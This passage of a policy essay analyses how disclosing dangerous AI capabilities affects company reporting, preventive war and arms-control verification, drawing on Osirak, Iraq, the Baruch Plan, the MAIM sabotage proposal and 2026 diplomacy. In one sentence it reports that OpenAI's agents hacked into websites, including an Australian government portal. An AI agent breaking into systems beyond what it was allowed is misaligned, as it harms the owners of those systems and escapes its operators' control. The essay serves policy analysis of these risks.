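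Protected reporting would reduce what a company loses by disclosing a dangerous capability. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. AI is a harder case because a dangerous model still exists after it is reported, whereas a pilot's mistake is already over. A government therefore could not promise to do nothing, but it could promise that a company that reported promptly would face no fine, and no restriction longer than the repair required. In the earlier example, if a report always led to a delay that cost $50 million, testing and reporting would cost $15 million on average, far less than the $40 million risk of not testing.

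With outside testing, the developer no longer decides whether a model is checked for dangerous capabilities. After the shutdown, Anthropic offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff support and computing power. But testers still depend on the developer for access, and their results can go out of date quickly, as Britain's first tests of Mythos Preview did within a month.

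Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it unlocks, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily others could find the bypass. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure because many other models could do the same. Developers benefit from a lenient scale, so regulators would need a say in setting the thresholds.

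The Atlantic Council proposes limits on the government as well. It would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside NIST, in charge of safety reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only on the center's written finding. The Council recognises that companies may stop sharing information with a tester whose findings can be used to restrict their models, so it recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer. An emergency order would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June shutdown ended well within 30 days, but under these rules the Commerce Department would have had to state in writing what harm it expected.

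## When knowledge leads to sabotage or to agreement

In June 2026 the US government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because Anthropic is an American company. Neither the US nor China has such power over laboratories in the other country. A state that learns of a dangerous capability abroad can try to catch up, take preventive action (an attack or sabotage to stop the rival from becoming stronger later), or try to negotiate limits for both sides.

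### Why a state might strike first

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they may fail to find one when power is shifting. The rising state can't credibly promise to keep to a settlement once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

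Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years, each year in proportion to their chances of winning a war. State A would win 70% of the time now, but its rival is developing a weapon that will cut this to 20% next year. If they fight now, the winner keeps everything for both years and each side loses 10 from the war. Peace is worth 70 + 20 = 90 to A, and fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. Even if the rival gave A all 100 this year, peace would be worth only 120.

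A better deal exists on paper. If A got 140 of the total and the rival got 60, each would be 10 better off than in a war. But the rival would have to hand over at least 40 next year, when its strength would entitle A to only 20. A has no reason to believe it would, so A attacks. In general, A attacks if

(p₁ − p₂) × V > c + (1 − p₁) × V

where V is the yearly stake, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is the cost of war to A. The left side is what A loses from the shift in power. The right side is the cost of war plus the most the rival could still concede this year. Here 50 is greater than 10 + 30. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 35%, the left side would be 35 and the two could avoid war.

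### Attacking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that whether a state building a powerful new weapon is attacked depends on what its rival can see. If the rival could plainly see the weapon being built, and would attack to stop it, the state would have no reason to start. War becomes possible when the state can hope to arm unnoticed. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state is not arming at all.

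Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is secretly arming. Its rival's spies raise the alarm 80% of the time if the country is arming and 20% of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the country is arming is about 31%. If the weapon would do the rival 500 units of harm and attacking would do it 100, the rival attacks whenever that chance is above 20%. It therefore attacks after every alarm, and about 69% of its attacks hit a country that wasn't arming.

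An existence proof can make this worse or better. If news that the weapon is feasible raises the initial suspicion that the country is arming from 10% to 30%, the same alarm then raises it to 63%. But a mistaken attack becomes less likely if the accused country can show what it has and has not built.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

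The raid destroyed the reactor but seems to have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one afterwards. The new programme had to take the slower route of enriching uranium and was very inefficient. Even so, she found that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

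Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors dismantled the programme, so defenders of the raid can reply that the delay was enough. But Israel could not have planned on that war. The raid also made Iraq's nuclear work harder to monitor. French technicians worked at Osirak and international inspectors visited it, but Iraq hid its later programme well enough that the inspectors missed most of it until 1991.

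### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. International inspectors returned the following month and reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later. In 2004 the American team that searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

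Debs and Monteiro treat the invasion of Iraq as a mistaken preventive war of the kind their model predicts. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme in the 1980s, so its denials had little credibility. The American search team also found that Saddam Hussein had tried to convince Washington that he had no forbidden weapons while wanting Iran to think he might still have some, two aims that were hard to reconcile.

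The case fits the model less well in one respect, because the inspectors' findings should have lowered American suspicions but did not stop the war. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, so better information might not have been enough to prevent it.

States do not always strike, even when their fear is well founded. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but left it alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

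### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of preventive action could keep states from racing to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that a state racing towards superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing.

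They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their example of how a state might escalate has five steps:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for instance by degrading a training run or making its chips fail more often.
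3. Attack data centres or their power plants openly with cyberattacks, or delete code.
4. Attack data centres or power plants physically.
5. Widen the conflict by attacking many data centres or threatening things unrelated to AI.

The threat deters only if each side knows the other is ready to carry it out, and knows that this is understood. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain these steps to one another in advance. They also want large data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and an understanding that nobody will try to make them invulnerable. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence. Burying a data centre would in any case take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

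### Whether the threat would work

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Anthropic had to test Mythos Preview to learn how well it could hack, so a spy watching the training run might have seen nothing unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or Slack, the workplace messaging service. Such spying would reveal what the staff know about a model, but they may not know what it can do until late in its development.

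It is also hard to decide what should trigger an attack. In the nuclear standoff, each side threatens to respond to a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, the trigger is progress in research. If a state acts too early, it will attack commercial projects, but if it waits until a model is clearly dangerous, the developer may already have copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve customers. But the same chips can switch between the two kinds of work within a day.

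Critics worry most about escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

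Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks because these are less likely than missiles to start a war. Training runs often fail without interference, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. But hidden sabotage is a weaker deterrent, because a developer that blames its own software for a failed run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. An attacker that makes its role clear deters its rival but also invites retaliation.

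Sabotage is much better suited to stopping a project than to removing a capability that already exists. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had finished training the model, and OpenAI had a similar one nearly ready. Researchers at two or more companies know about the encryption weaknesses and have notes on them, so a foreign state could not remove that knowledge by destroying a data centre. It could still hope to delay the next model, and an announcement about the current one gives it a reason to try. Better hacking models may also make the cyberattacks easier, which lowers c in the condition for attacking.

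### Telling the Soviet Union about the bomb

Some scientists who knew about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima thought that telling other countries about it could prevent an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the Allied project, wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready, without giving technical details. He thought the Soviets would eventually build their own bomb whatever the Allies did. He also thought that if they first learned of the American bomb from its use, they would see the secrecy as hostile, and it would be much harder to agree on how to control such weapons.

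Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Churchill was hostile and Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, made a related argument to the US government. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, before representatives of the Allied nations, instead of first using it on a Japanese city without warning. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It warned that without an agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of nuclear weapons. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised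 that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government went ahead with the bombing.

Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so Bohr's plan would have revealed little about whether a bomb was possible. But it would have created common knowledge. Stalin would have known that the Americans had chosen to tell him, and the two governments could have discussed the bomb openly. Instead, at Potsdam in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

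More candour probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. A state that learns its rival will soon have a decisive weapon has good reason to want its own, even if the rival tells it openly. Bohr's argument about timing was stronger, because any chance of agreement was likely to shrink once one side had used the bomb and the other had committed itself to copying it.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control only after the atomic bombing of Japan. On 14 June 1946 Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and could inspect any country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of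 the Security Council could veto the punishment.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying atomic weapons before discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to stop their programme and open their territory while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

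The United Nations' atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of 1946, by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The veto provision gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. A milder text would probably have failed too, because Stalin had ordered his own bomb in August 1945 and inspectors would have found the programme.

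### How much inspection is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this difficulty is general. Inspection must show enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but it may also reveal secrets that make the state easier to attack. A treaty is possible only if some level of inspection can prove compliance without revealing too much.

A simple model shows how the range of workable inspection levels can disappear. Let m be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. A state gains 50 from undetected cheating and loses 100 if caught, so it expects to gain from cheating unless m is at least 1/3. Suppose the treaty is worth 30 to each state, and each loses 60 × m from the secrets that inspection exposes. Each state then accepts inspection up to m = 1/2, so any level from 1/3 to 1/2 works. If the secrets are twice as valuable, each state accepts inspection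 only up to m = 1/4, and no treaty is possible, even though both would benefit from one that needed no inspection.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, Saddam feared that inspectors who could search anywhere for weapons would also learn how he protected himself. The fear had some basis, since reports in 1999 said that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. He obstructed the inspectors, which looked like evidence of hidden weapons and raised the suspicion that led to the 2003 invasion.

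Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, makes the trade-off harsher. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two properties. The first is how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. The more widespread it is, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Agreement is hardest when the technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Long-range missiles are comparatively easy to limit because they have few civilian uses and are kept in few places.

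Limits on dangerous AI capabilities are hard to verify for two reasons. A model can use the same skill to repair a browser or break into one, and companies and armed forces also use the same models for many other purposes. To confirm that a laboratory was not working on codebreaking, an inspector might need to read its researchers' notes, the material a spy would most want.

Inspectors could more easily count chips. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites can find undeclared data centres and that tamper-evident cameras can confirm that declared chips are still there. These methods show where the chips are, but not what they are computing. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips less useful.

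Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. Such a system could examine a facility's code and report only whether it complied with the agreement, so no human inspector would learn the facility's secrets. In the small model, this would reduce the harm from exposure without lowering m. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector or learned how to fool it.

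### Whether states want to stop

A workable inspection system is of little use unless both states would rather stop than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, pausing can serve each state's own interest if losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning.

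In Roussel and colleagues' model, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages states to race, because the leader becomes confident and the laggard desperate, while fear of losing control encourages them to pause. An announcement that a model is both powerful and dangerous could therefore lead states to do either, depending on whether they take the power or the danger more seriously. Roussel and colleagues rely on surveys and open letters to argue that fear is growing, but these are indirect evidence about governments, which may worry more about a rival than their voters do.

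### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. By then the letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

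In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

How much of its lead the United States would lose during that wait depends on how far behind foreign rivals are. President Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year, in which case a 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter of the lead. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as the Reuters source said, the wait would use up all of it.

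Fudenberg and Koh report the criticism that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). The criticism is reasonable, since a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. But the delay would hurt the company with the strongest model most, and in November that could well have been Anthropic.

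There is little evidence that Mythos caused these calls, though they came after it. The letter was about AI systems automating AI research, not hacking. Its signatories worked inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models, so they did not need an announcement to learn what was possible.

### Paris, the United Nations and China

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to report their systems' known capabilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive" results of evaluations. This is a modest version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because other countries would most want to check a model's most dangerous abilities, which its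 developer has the best reason to keep secret.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

The Paris meeting continued discussions from the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. Five days before the summit, Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so the leaders in Évian had a recent example of the risk of depending on another country's models. The Call's evaluations give particular attention to cyberattacks, which is also consistent with a response to Mythos, but they cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control as well. A link between the Call and Mythos is plausible, though no public statement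 by the organisers establishes it.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The dangers he listed ranged from military targeting to false information, so his appeal is hard to attribute to any single capability.

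The US-China talks also deal with several dangers at once. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking of infrastructure, bioweapons, military use, mass surveillance and uncontrolled AI agents among the shared concerns. Uncontrolled agents drew attention after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. The article does not say that these hacks prompted the agreement, but they show when a channel might help. If such an agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A channel could help Washington explain, provided the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and who answers.

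Such a channel needs no inspectors, so neither side has to expose anything to set it up. A treaty limiting capabilities would be far harder, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said one was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump seemed to agree, saying after the September summit, "The United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He added that a country in the lead should not open its technology to others.

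The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump later said both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

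All of this happened before OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the encryption weaknesses on 5 December. American officials had known about them earlier, possibly since the summer, so this knowledge could have influenced what they said to China, but nobody has reported that it did. The new channel could in principle carry a warning about such a weakness, but Bessent described it as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and a flaw that nobody has yet exploited may not count as one.
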